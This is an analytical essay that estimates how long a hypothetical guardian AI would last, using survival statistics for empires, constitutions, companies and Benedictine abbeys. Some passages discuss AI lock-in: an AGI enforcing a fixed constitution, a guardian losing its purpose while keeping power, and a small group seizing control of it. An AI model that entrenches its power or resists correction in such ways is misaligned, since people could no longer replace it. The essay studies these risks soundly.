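# The lifespans of human institutions as evidence about how long an AI guardian would last

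## Why judge an AI guardian by the lifespans of human institutions?

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence, far more capable than any person, that would hold lasting power and use it to protect humanity from catastrophes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Proposals for such a system raise questions about whether its builders could give it the right goals, who would have the authority to switch it on and, less obviously, how long the arrangement would last. People have founded many institutions that they hoped would endure, including empires, constitutions, churches, firms and flood-defence boards, and historians know roughly when many of these ended and why. Their lifespans are some of the only direct evidence about how long governing arrangements last.

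Proposals for an AI guardian have included both temporary and permanent versions from early on. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel's 2012 paper *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* described an "AI Nanny" with mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers. It would hold off the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, either for ever or until people understood how to bring it about safely. Elsewhere Goertzel described the temporary version as a way to keep the planet under control while humanity works on the harder problem.

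More recent arguments for a protective AI often leave out the time limit. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, traced one such argument to five speakers. They argued that humanity faces threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, that a superintelligent AI could identify and neutralise them, and that AI is therefore more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it. The premises don't include how long the protection would last, and they probably should, because knowledge of how to make a weapon stays in the world once someone has it. If an AI protected people well for two centuries and then stopped, the danger would fall on people who had never had to deal with it.

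How bad that would be depends on whether anyone else could step in. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" for a case where nobody could. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Bostrom imagines that such a machine could enforce just a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life.

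Guardian and singleton are different ideas, since a guardian has a particular task and a singleton has no rivals. A world dictatorship would be a singleton even if it guarded nobody. An AI that inspected laboratories with the permission of several great powers, any of which could shut it down, would be a guardian without being a singleton. But the more ambitious proposals need an AI that is both, because it cannot stop a state from building the weapon unless it can overrule that state.

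A singleton might also arise without anyone planning a guardian. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers this possibility in its note *AGI and World Government* (2026). If the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task about as well as a person) quickly led to superintelligence, its lead might grow so large that the project became a world government in practice. The note favours an interim arrangement whose members would renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. That matters a lot to the question of lifespan, as the arithmetic below shows.

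If a state stagnates, its rivals may overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and techniques and examples arrive from abroad. Bostrom points out that a bad singleton would lack these protections, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside itself to reduce the hazard. With a singleton, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." Every empire so far has fallen in a world that contained other governments. A sole guardian would have no other governments around it, and if everyone's safety depended on it, everyone could die when it failed.

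### Two ways to estimate a lifespan

There are no guardian AIs to observe, so a forecaster can start from the most similar things that have existed. These form a reference class, the group of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. If the class is empires, the forecaster collects their dates, works out what share lasted a century or a millennium, and uses those shares as the starting odds for a guardian AI. In *Will World Government Rot?*, the economist Robin Hanson appeals to records of this kind to suggest that a world government might decay as software, legal codes, firms and empires do.

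Counting past institutional failures is useful because the count includes failures from every cause, even causes nobody foresaw. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for forecasting from past cases for much the same reason. They had found that people who reason from the details of their own plans tend to be too optimistic.

The hard part is choosing the reference class, the group of things whose lifespans we use to estimate the AI's. A guardian AI would be a governing power, like an empire, with a founding charter, like a state's constitution. It would also be software and a body with a duty to protect. Empires, constitutions and software products have very different lifespans, and statistics alone cannot show which of them an AI most resembles. The strictest reference class would be singletons, meaning single powers that govern the whole world, and none has ever existed.

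The alternative is to start from how the AI would be built. The philosopher William MacAskill gives an example in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a dominant power wants to fix a constitution indefinitely. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with enforcing it as the AGI's goal, and puts military and police machines under the constitution's authority. It stores copies of the AGI in several places and periodically reloads the untouched original to check that the working copies, which continue to learn, have kept to their purpose. One can then check which of the usual causes of a regime's collapse could still occur. The founder's death or a fire at one site would matter little. Reasoning in this way, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI-run institutions could pursue a chosen set of values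 for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

So the two methods can differ by a factor of many thousands. The disagreement depends largely on whether the processes that produced the historical record would still operate under an AI guardian. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. If that comparison holds, the number of past upheavals is a poor guide to what happens once history has settled.

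That is a fair point, but reasoning from design has two weaknesses. First, it can rule out only the causes of failure that somebody has thought of, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift in an AI's values. Second, they argue mainly about what well-resourced builders could achieve if they put in the effort. The historical record covers institutions as people actually built them, often in a hurry and after a compromise. A real guardian might be more like those institutions than like the best design on paper.

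It seems sensible to use both, taking the record as the starting odds and then considering, one at a time, which causes of failure would also affect an AI. Simple mathematics shows how much such adjustments can change the odds.

### The arithmetic of survival

The survival function, S(t), is the probability that something still exists after t years. For a set of institutions that have all ended, we can calculate S(t) as the fraction that lasted at least t years. Ciliberti (2025) did this for 168 empires in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*.

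The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a thing ends, given that it has lasted until then. For example, few people die at the age of 100, because few live that long, but the hazard at 100 is very high.

If the hazard is the same every year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is that number multiplied by itself t times. For small h this comes very close to

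S(t) = exp(−ht),

where exp is the exponential function. Engineers use the same formula for the failure of components. As NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's reliability handbook, sets out, the mean lifetime is then 1/h and the median is about 0.693/h. The median is also the half-life, the time in which half of the group has ended.

Samuel Arbesman found that ancient empires lasted a mean of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. An exponential distribution with that mean has a yearly hazard of 1/220, or about 0.45%, and a half-life of about 152 years. The chance of lasting 1,000 years is exp(−1,000/220), or about 1%. The chance of lasting 10,000 years is that chance raised to the tenth power, exp(−10,000/220), or about 2 in 10^20.

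Under a constant hazard, an institution's age doesn't affect its chance of lasting another t years. If it has already lasted s years, that chance is S(s + t) divided by S(s), which is again exp(−ht). Statisticians call such a lifetime memoryless. An empire that had stood for 500 years would have the same 1% chance of lasting another 1,000 as one founded yesterday.

Whether real institutions behave like this is an empirical question. NIST recommends the exponential for the middle of a component's life, when the hazard is roughly constant because early faults have passed and wear has not set in. If the hazard changes with age, we replace ht with the sum of the yearly hazards so far and keep the rest of the method. A guardian's hazard might well change. MacAskill describes rulers who use ten secure years to make the next twenty secure, and those twenty to secure the next forty, a process he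 calls "lock-in escape velocity". Their hazard would fall over time, so the simple formula would underestimate how long they last.

By the same formula, an argument from design has to show that an AI is immune to some of the causes that end institutions. When these causes are independent, their hazards add up, so immunity to one of them subtracts its hazard from the total. As an illustration, if four-fifths of the hazard to empires came from causes an AI would not face, the hazard would drop from 1/220 to 1/1,100.

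| Period | Chance of lasting, at the empires' hazard | Chance of lasting, with four-fifths of the hazard removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 80% | 96% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 40% |
| 10,000 years | 2 in 10^20 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 10^1974 | 1 in 10^395 |

Even the unadjusted figures are tolerable for a temporary guardian, although a one-in-five chance of failure within 50 years is uncomfortable when the stakes are this high. The adjustment makes a large difference over a thousand years but is far from enough over ten thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a guardian would need a hazard of about 7 in 10 million per year, some 6,600 times lower than that of the empires. At that range, the forecast depends almost entirely on the small risks that remain once the familiar ones are gone, which are the hardest to measure from history or engineering.

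### What has to survive

All of this assumes that we can tell when an institution has ended, which is often hard. The East India Company received a charter to trade in 1600 and went on to rule much of India. The British Parliament closed its trading business in 1833, transferred its governing powers to the Crown in 1858 and dissolved it in 1874. So the company lasted 233 years if we count to the end of its original purpose, 258 if we count to the end of its power and 274 if we count to its dissolution. Someone who thinks it became a different kind of body in 1765, when it acquired the right to collect Bengal's taxes, would say 165.

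Any institution can keep existing after it loses its power, or keep its power after its purpose changes, and writers on lifespans do not all measure the same thing. Ciliberti uses power as the test, counting as empires those political entities that could enforce their laws over subordinate peoples. Applying that test still requires choices. In his data, Rome and Byzantium count as one long empire, but every Chinese dynasty counts as a separate one. Hanson is concerned with purpose when he remarks, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. MacAskill, whose view Hanson disputes, also thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether a particular regime does.

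A guardian AI protects people only while it exists, has the power to act and still serves its original purpose. If it had a 1 in 220 chance each year of losing its power, and an independent 1 in 220 chance of losing its purpose, its protection would last about 110 years on average. The chance of that protection lasting 1,000 years would be about 0.01%, compared with 1% if the guardian faced only one of these risks. Figures for how long institutions kept their names and offices are at best an upper limit on how long they did the job their founders gave them.

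The two failures also have different consequences. If a guardian lost its power, people would be exposed to the old dangers, but they could perhaps build another. A guardian that lost its purpose but kept its power could stop them, so it would be better if it didn't last long. Hanson later added this worry to his earlier one about decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, the most troubling case is a world government that works well but has bad values. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be "perpetually stable".

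## How long have states and empires lasted?

Most states and empires have lasted a few centuries. Published averages range from 155 to 326 years, depending on which states researchers included and what they counted as an end. Researchers disagree about whether an old state is more likely than a young one to end in the next year.

The yearly hazard of 1/220 used above comes from Arbesman's mean lifespan of 220 years for 41 empires that existed between 3000 BC and AD 600. He took the figures from Rein Taagepera, a political scientist who had compiled the sizes and durations of ancient empires in the 1970s. The lifespans ranged from about 30 years for the Yuen-Yuen empire of Central Asia to about 1,000 for Elam, in what is now Iran. Arbesman concluded in 2011 that they fit an exponential distribution, which would mean that an empire's risk of ending in any given year did not depend on how long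 it had already lasted.

### How to tell whether states age

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death, can tell an ageing population from an ageless one. The researcher calculates what share of the members that reached a given age ended soon afterwards, which estimates the hazard at that age. The hazard rises with age in an ageing population and stays the same in an ageless one, such as a collection of radioactive atoms. A person's risk of dying, for example, roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

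Discover printed Arbesman's data in full, and 41 empires are few enough to do the sum by hand.

| Age | Empires that reached it | Ended within the next century | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 14 | 34% |
| 100 | 27 | 9 | 33% |
| 200 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| 300 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 400 | 6 | 2 | 33% |

An exponential distribution with a mean of 220 years would give 37% in every row, which fits the table well. But so few empires remain in the lower rows that a moderate rise in the hazard would be hard to see. The shares also depend on rounding. Four of the empires have a listed life of exactly one century, and the table counts them as having reached 100 years. If they fell just short, the first share would be 44% and the second 22%. With a sample this small, the lack of any sign of ageing is only weak evidence that the hazard stays constant.

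### Do states become more fragile?

Ciliberti repeated the test on his 168 empires, which span about five thousand years and include some as recent as the Third Reich. They lasted a mean of 298 years and a median of 210, close to the median of 207 for an exponential distribution with the same mean. He also ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed survival curve and the exponential one. If lifetimes were exponential, a gap at least that large would turn up in 71% of samples.

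That percentage is somewhat too high because Ciliberti tested the curve on the same data he used to fit it, but correcting it probably wouldn't change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that he didn't compare the exponential with a curve that allows for ageing. As he acknowledges, the test shows only a lack of evidence against the exponential.

A larger study, *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and Xu, 2023), found that states do age. Among 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. The study left out later states, partly because some still exist and partly because modern states have fundamentally different dynamics (Resource, *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan*, 2023). The best evidence for ageing therefore comes from agrarian societies, which are very different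 from a guardian AI.

Their dates came from MOROS, the Mortality of States dataset, which Luke Kemp, a scholar of societal collapse, built with a research assistant. Kemp describes several checks on the result in a BBC article, *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team found the same pattern in 291 states from Seshat, a world history databank that archaeologists and historians maintain. The pattern also remained when they removed dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. Where historians disagreed about a date, the team used both the earliest and latest estimates.

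The match between the two databases is weaker support than it seems, though. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) lists Seshat among its main sources, so both databases probably include many of the same states with the same dates.

| Study | Sample | Period | Risk of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | 3000 BC to AD 600 | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | About 5,000 years, into the 20th century | Constant |
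| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states | 2000 BC to AD 1800 | Rises for about 200 years, then constant |

Kemp thinks Arbesman's sample was too limited, since it stops at AD 600 and omits some empires from before then. That may well explain why Arbesman saw no ageing. Ciliberti's result is harder to explain this way, because his sample is four times as large and covers a longer period than that of Scheffer and colleagues. However, Ciliberti counted only powers that ruled over subordinate peoples, while MOROS includes any state whose rule extended beyond a single city. Perhaps ordinary states age and empires do not, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

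The databases may also be missing many short-lived states, because a state that collapsed after five years is less likely to appear in an encyclopaedia than one that lasted fifty. If so, young states will look safer than they were, and the hazard will appear to rise with age even if it was constant.

The disagreement matters for a guardian because two populations of states can have the same average lifespan but different chances of ending early or lasting very long. Suppose the average is 300 years in both. In one, the hazard, or yearly risk of ending, is always 1/300. In the other, it starts at zero, climbs steadily for 200 years and then stays at about 0.48%, the level needed to give the same average. The ageless states have a 15% chance of ending within their first 50 years, compared with 3% for the ageing ones. But 3.6% of the ageless states survive for a thousand years, compared with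 1.3% of the ageing ones. Real states surely faced some danger in their first year, so this example exaggerates the difference. Still, if guardians aged as states may have done, a temporary guardian would be more likely to last as long as it was needed, while a permanent one would be less likely to survive over the very long term.

### Why a state might weaken with age

Scheffer and colleagues suggest four processes that could wear a state down over two centuries: damage to its environment, growing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that extract wealth from most people for the benefit of a few. Kemp's BBC article adds conflict within the elite, and the disease and violence that may come with crowded cities. These are hypotheses. The survival analysis used only founding and ending dates, which cannot show which process was at work.

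Some indirect evidence comes from societies that archaeologists can follow year by year. A society that is losing resilience should recover more slowly from each drought or bad harvest as it approaches a breakdown. Kemp reports that researchers found this slower recovery among the first farmers of Europe and among the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which had crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* suggests that people could put up with a failing order for so long because an elite benefits from it, people are reluctant to abandon what they have invested in, and it is hard to dissent when most neighbours conform. Then trust breaks down, and its loss spreads quickly. The Pueblo cycles lasted about two centuries on average, similar to the period over which the risk to states rose. But this is evidence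 from only four crises in one region, and these were farming communities without state institutions.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, put the idea of growing complexity into an equation. They model an empire's territory x, as a share of its peak, by

dx/dt = r x (1 − exp(αt)),

where t is the number of years since the peak (negative before it), r is the empire's natural rate of growth, and α is the rate at which the burden of running it increases. Long before the peak, exp(αt) is close to zero and the empire grows at almost the full rate r. At the peak it equals one, so growth stops. After that the burden keeps compounding and the territory shrinks. The researchers call this burden the "chronophage", or time-eater.

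They fitted the curve to fourteen empires, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. For Britain, the fitted α was about 7% a year, so the burden doubled every ten years. As a check, they compare this with the British Colonial Service, which grew by 5% to 7% a year, from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. For Qing China, they compare the fitted rate with government spending, which rose by about 2% a year over long periods.

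The model is not good evidence that empires have to age, because all fourteen empires had already risen and fallen, and the equation can only produce a rise followed by a fall. The researchers also removed some sudden losses of territory from the data because they thought these probably reflected how historians record areas. One was Portugal's loss of 90% of its empire between 1820 and 1822. That loss was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, and smoothing it out makes a sudden break look like a gradual decline.

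In Ciliberti's larger sample, by contrast, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to their maximum size and stayed there until they ended. Only longer-lived empires shrank noticeably first, over roughly the last fifth of their lives. He measured size by counting the modern countries an empire covered, which is crude and could hide a slow loss of territory. But if he is right, many empires showed little warning in their size, and people relying on a guardian could not assume that they would see it weaken before it failed.

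### Rulers and dynasties

The reigns of individual rulers provide more data than empires do. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to AD 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of 10 years, or a hazard of about 7% a year. The length of a reign did not depend on the emperor's age when it began, which is surprising because the risk of death rises with age.

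An earlier paper, *Brittle power* (Khmaladze, Brownrigg and Haywood, 2007), reported the same pattern for Roman emperors. The statistician Yakov Nikitin summarises its explanation in a 2018 lecture, *A Survey of Tests for Exponentiality with Application to Historic Data*. A ruler faces many threats but is also well protected, so only an exceptionally strong challenge can end the reign. Such challenges are rare and arrive at random, which makes the hazard constant. The argument might apply quite well to a guardian AI. If its builders protected it against every ordinary threat, only rare and extreme events could bring it down, and a long quiet period would be little evidence of when the next one would come.

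Nikitin doubts that the Roman data support the theory. Khmaladze and colleagues had used one test on 53 reigns between AD 96 and 395. When Nikitin applied other tests to the same reigns, only some of them rejected the exponential distribution. For a longer list of 76 emperors, five of seven tests rejected it. He suspects that the original test was not sensitive enough. The same worry applies to the studies of empires, where Ciliberti also relied on a single test.

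Other researchers have measured how long Roman emperors survived before a violent death, rather than how long they reigned. The engineer Joseph Saleh examined the 69 emperors from Augustus to Theodosius, 43 of whom died by murder, suicide or battle (Georgia Tech, 2020). Ramos, Costa and colleagues (2021) reanalysed his data in *Power laws in the Roman Empire*. For an emperor such as Titus, who probably died of natural causes after two years in power, we know only that he avoided a violent death for that long. Ramos and colleagues therefore count him as a survivor for those two years and then drop him from the calculation. Statisticians call this censoring, and they treat institutions that still exist the same way.

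The risk of a violent death followed a power law, falling in inverse proportion to the time an emperor had already served. Among emperors counted as at risk in the model, the yearly chance of a violent death was about 38% after one year on the throne and about 4% after ten. It jumped at 13 years, then began to fall again.

The jump at 13 years is less convincing, because few emperors reigned long enough to test it. When Ramos and colleagues added the Byzantine emperors, for a total of 175, they needed four such breaks to describe the data. A curve with four breaks can fit many sets of reigns, so calling it a power law does not explain much. The danger early in a reign seems better supported. It is the opposite of the "benefit of youth" that Scheffer and colleagues found in states, as quoted in Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024). A guardian might resemble a new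 emperor more than a new state if its rivals saw the first few years as their last chance to stop it.

Dynasties are an intermediate case between rulers and states. Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of about 300 years over the past two millennia, according to Washington State University. This limit may be due to chance rather than ageing. Kemp mentions a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and AD 1912. If these had followed one another without gaps or overlaps, they would have averaged 97 years each. With an average of about a century and a constant hazard, the chance that none of the 22 would last more than 300 years is roughly one in three. The study found a power law, which has no upper limit.

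China had emperors for more than two thousand years, although half of them ruled for ten years or less. An office or other arrangement can last much longer than the people or parts in it if there is a reliable way to replace them.

### What counts as the end of a state?

Most of the figures above depend on a judgment about when a state ended, and Kemp acknowledges that these judgments are uncertain. MOROS as a whole covers more than 440 states, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, and its dates follow the periods historians commonly use. Some of the endings were collapses in which government, trade and cities disappeared, others were changes of constitution, such as Rome's move from republic to empire, and some were only changes of dynasty after a coup.

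CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, describes a stricter version of the dataset in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Another version contains just the 59 "mega-empires" that exceeded a million square kilometres. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) puts the average life of a state at 326 years but that of a mega-empire at only 155. A guardian would have to cover the whole world, so the shorter average for mega-empires is discouraging. However, many of the largest empires grew by rapid conquest and then had to hold the territory they had taken, which may have shortened their lives more than their size did.

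The choice of which states to include also has a large effect. Kemp left out 30 polities because their dates were too uncertain or because it was unclear whether they were states. They included Elam and Venice, two of the five longest-lived entries in Ciliberti's data, and the Papal States, which lasted more than a thousand years. Elam alone raises Arbesman's average by about 20 years. The sources also disagree widely about lifespans. Elam's is about 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's.

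Rome shows how far apart the definitions can be even when historians know the dates well.

| What has to continue | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|
| The Republic | 509 BC to 27 BC | 482 |
| Rule by emperors in the west | 27 BC to AD 476 | 502 |
| Rule by emperors, until crusaders took Constantinople | 27 BC to AD 1204 | 1,230 |
| Rule by emperors, until the Ottomans took Constantinople | 27 BC to AD 1453 | 1,479 |
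| A Roman state under either constitution | 509 BC to AD 1453 | 1,961 |

The longest of these lifespans is about four times the shortest. Arbesman's data give another answer, with Rome at about 400 years and Byzantium, as a separate empire, at 350. Constantinople did not finally fall until more than a thousand years after the empire was divided in 395, so the 350-year figure makes sense only if Byzantium stopped counting as an empire long before it stopped existing. Kemp's BBC article gives one possible reason, the large loss of territory to the Islamic caliphates in the seventh century.

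Even the strict 25-year rule leaves room for argument about whether the Byzantine Empire ended in 1204. Crusaders took Constantinople that year and held it for 57 years, but Byzantine exiles kept an independent state at Nicaea throughout and retook the city in 1261.

The end of an empire also affected people differently depending on where they lived. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360. By the age of sixty, she would have seen the towns, coinage and soldiers disappear. An aristocrat in southern France over the same years would have noticed little except a change in who collected the taxes. Britain lost the western empire's protection more than fifty years before that empire ended. A guardian might likewise stop protecting some people long before others.

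The broader definition of an ending is probably more useful than the strict one for judging a guardian. If a small group seized control of the AI and left all its machines running, that would not be an ending under the strict definition. The takeover would be more like a change of dynasty, and people's safety would depend on what the new rulers wanted.

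## How long have constitutions, companies and religious houses lasted?

Written constitutions and listed companies have typically lasted one or two decades, far less than most states. Benedictine abbeys in southern Germany and Switzerland lasted more than four centuries on average. All three resemble a guardian AI in ways that an empire doesn't. A constitution is a set of standing instructions for people not yet born, a company is an organisation that its founders designed, and an abbey is a community that lives by a written rule.

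### Constitutions

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, tried to list every constitution that any independent state had adopted since 1789. They found 792. By 2006, governments had replaced 518 and suspended another 82, while 192 remained in force. They counted a constitution as ended if a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. A constitution amended through that procedure counted as the same one, however much of it changed.

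By one estimate, half of constitutions end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. About 7% end before their second birthday. Western European constitutions last 32 years on average, compared with 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. A coup roughly doubled the risk that a constitution would end, and defeat in war raised it by about half, although more than half of constitutions survived such shocks. The end of a constitution is often less dramatic than the end of a state. Only about half of constitutional replacements came within three years of a change of regime.

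Other published averages from the same project range from 8 to 19 years, mainly, it seems, because there are two ways to count. An early draft by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006) gives a mean of 14.9 years and a median of 8. These look like plain averages of how long each constitution had been in force by the time the researchers counted, so one that dated from 2000 and was still in force in 2005 would have a lifespan of five years. The median of 18 comes from a survival curve, which treats such a constitution as censored, like the emperors who died of natural causes. The median of 19 in their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, is probably the same kind of estimate. So 18 or 19 years is the better guide to how long a new constitution will last.

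The 2007 paper also gives a mean of 17 years, but if half of constitutions reach 18 years and 19% reach 50, the mean should be well above 20. The 17 is probably another plain average, which rose as the list grew from 736 constitutions to 792. A University of Illinois article published between the two papers, *well constituted constitutions* (2007), gave 16. The publisher's description of *The Endurance of National Constitutions* gives a median of nine years, which may be a misprint for nineteen.

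The hazard seems to rise while a constitution is young and fall later, but the estimated peaks changed with each version of the research. In the 2006 draft, the hazard peaked in a constitution's early forties and again at about 140 years. In the 2007 paper, the peaks were at about 10 and 35. The book has a single peak at 15, when about 27 in every 1,000 constitutions end each year, and a rate of about 20 in 1,000 by the age of 50, according to an extract in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009). These rates are too low to fit the book's own median lifespan, because even a constant hazard of 27 in 1,000 would give a median of about 25 years. The general shape is more believable than the exact rates. If it is right, old constitutions are somewhat safer than those in their teens, whereas Scheffer and colleagues found no such fall in risk among old states.

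### Why flexible constitutions last longer

According to the abstract of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an inclusive adoption process, a flexible amendment procedure, and specific text help a constitution last.

Inclusion matters because a constitution cannot enforce itself. If a president ignores a limit on his power, a citizen who protests alone will probably achieve nothing and suffer for it. People need to know that others will join them, and they can use a rule that everyone knows and respects to judge when to act together. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions lasted longer if voters or an elected convention had ratified them, but only in democracies. The evidence on specificity is weaker. The team measured it by counting words and found that wordier constitutions lasted slightly longer, although they had expected these to be harder to adapt and so to end sooner.

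Flexibility had one of the largest effects on how long constitutions lasted. A leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids can obey, change the rule by legal means, or throw out the constitution. Brazil's constitution of 1934 would have prevented President Getúlio Vargas from standing again in 1938, so in 1937 he declared it void and issued a new one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted to stay on, but they were able to amend their constitutions, which survived without the old term limits.

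Elkins and colleagues used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how likely an amendment was in a given year. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. Giving courts the power to reinterpret the text lowered the risk of a constitution ending in a given year by about 43%. Ginsburg and Melton credited the survival of Norway's 1814 constitution mainly to the ease of changing it, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). The same article reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached the age of 100.

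Part of this effect comes from counting a constitution as surviving even when it is heavily amended. South Korea has rewritten its constitution thoroughly by amendment, and Chile kept Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution through its return to democracy by amending it heavily. A flexible constitution may therefore last a long time while losing most of its original content. Amendments were generally modest, though. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier versions, compared with 0.53 between replacement constitutions and their predecessors.

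The human record is awkward for anyone who wants to give a guardian AI a mandate that never changes. When amendment is banned, people who dislike a rule can only obey it or discard the whole arrangement. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade amendment for ten years, and the country had a new constitution by 1831. But if the guardian's founders allow amendments, later generations could keep the guardian and vote to remove its protection.

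A compromise would be to make the guardian's methods easy to change and its purpose very hard to change. Mexico offers some encouragement, since no president has served a second term under its 1917 constitution. Elkins and colleagues attribute this to the document's great legitimacy, which its drafters could not have guaranteed.

A guardian might also be strong enough to enforce a rigid mandate against everyone who wanted to discard it. Rigidity would then no longer shorten its life, but people would have to live with whatever its founders failed to foresee. Germany's constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to the railways and telegraphs of its day.

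### Companies

Companies provide a much larger sample. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, studied more than 25,000 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. A company's chance of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on its age, and half of the companies disappeared within about ten years. This was true in every sector they examined. The estimated half-life was 7 years when the researchers left out companies still trading at the end of the period, and 10 to 12 years when they included them.

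A company "died" in this study when it stopped reporting sales, and few of the deaths were clear failures. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of them, bankruptcy 4.5% and liquidation 3.5%. Most of the remaining companies left the stock market or disappeared for reasons classed as "other" in the database. An acquired company could therefore count as dead even if it kept its staff and products for decades. A company that changed its whole business did not count as dead if it kept reporting sales.

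A guardian with no rivals could not lose its independence in a merger, but this immunity would not help it much. If mergers are independent of the other causes, removing them cuts the hazard by 45% and raises the half-life from about 10 years to about 18.

Daepp and colleagues also dated a company's birth from its first reported sales in the database, usually well after its founding, so they missed the most dangerous years. Richmond and Roehner (2022), in *On the Mortality of Companies*, fitted a curve to data on American businesses that started between 1947 and 1954. By their formula, about 60% survived the first year and 20% survived ten. The hazard fell in inverse proportion to age, much as the hazard of violent death did for Roman emperors. The constant hazard that Daepp and colleagues found therefore describes companies that had already survived their early years.

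Richmond and Roehner argue that the hazard starts to rise again after 20 to 30 years. Their evidence is 53 companies that were in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest listed companies, when it began in 1984 but not in 2021. They left out the companies that remained in the index, which makes old age look more dangerous than it is because the survivors include some of the oldest companies. The much larger sample of Daepp and colleagues shows little sign of ageing, and if anything it contains more very old companies than a constant hazard would predict.

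### Religious houses

*The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) collects the dates of every Benedictine abbey for monks that ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland. The 133 abbeys had lasted 604 years on average. The paper then leaves out the years before 1000, when a distinctly Benedictine way of life had not yet developed, and counts an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two, which gives 150 abbeys with an average life of 463 years. This average includes 25 abbeys that are still open, so it will rise if they last.

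A later paper, *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance* (Inauen, Rost and colleagues, 2010), puts an abbey's chance of lasting 500 years at one-half, and its chance of lasting 1,000 at a little over 10%. It contrasts this with American listed companies, half of which had existed for less than 23 years. But most of those companies were still trading and had not reached their full lifespans, so the comparison exaggerates the abbeys' advantage.

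Abbeys had several protections against greedy or incompetent leaders. The monks elected their abbot and voted on important business. A newcomer lived in the abbey for a few months, then spent a year on probation and three years under temporary vows before the monks decided whether to accept him for life. Every four or five years, delegates from the regional association of abbeys came to inspect the accounts, question the monks and look for abuses of authority.

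At Engelberg, a Swiss abbey that dates from 1120, these checks seem to have worked fairly well. Inauen and colleagues used local histories to sort its abbots into good and bad. The good ones held office for 19.4 years on average and the bad ones for 7.5, even though abbots had the post for life. Outsiders had interfered in the election of 67% of the bad abbots but only 11% of the good ones. The sorting may be unfair to abbots with short reigns, who had less time to do anything a chronicler would praise, but that bias would not as easily explain the link with outside interference.

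Of the 150 abbeys, 40 closed because of what the researchers call agency problems, in which leaders serve themselves or govern badly. That is about a quarter of all the abbeys and a third of the 125 that closed. The category is broader than misconduct. Twenty closed because of mismanagement, usually a mix of debt, poor discipline and too few recruits. Eleven became collegiate churches, whose clergy could own private property, and nine lost their independence, in some cases to a bishop or a rival abbey.

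Another 79 abbeys closed because of outside events, mostly the Reformation and the seizure of church property in the early nineteenth century. According to the dates in the researchers' appendix, more than 50 abbeys closed between 1802 and 1806, about four-fifths of those open at the time. Rost and colleagues argue that good management made no difference to these closures, though they accept that the abbeys' wealth may have helped turn opinion against them.

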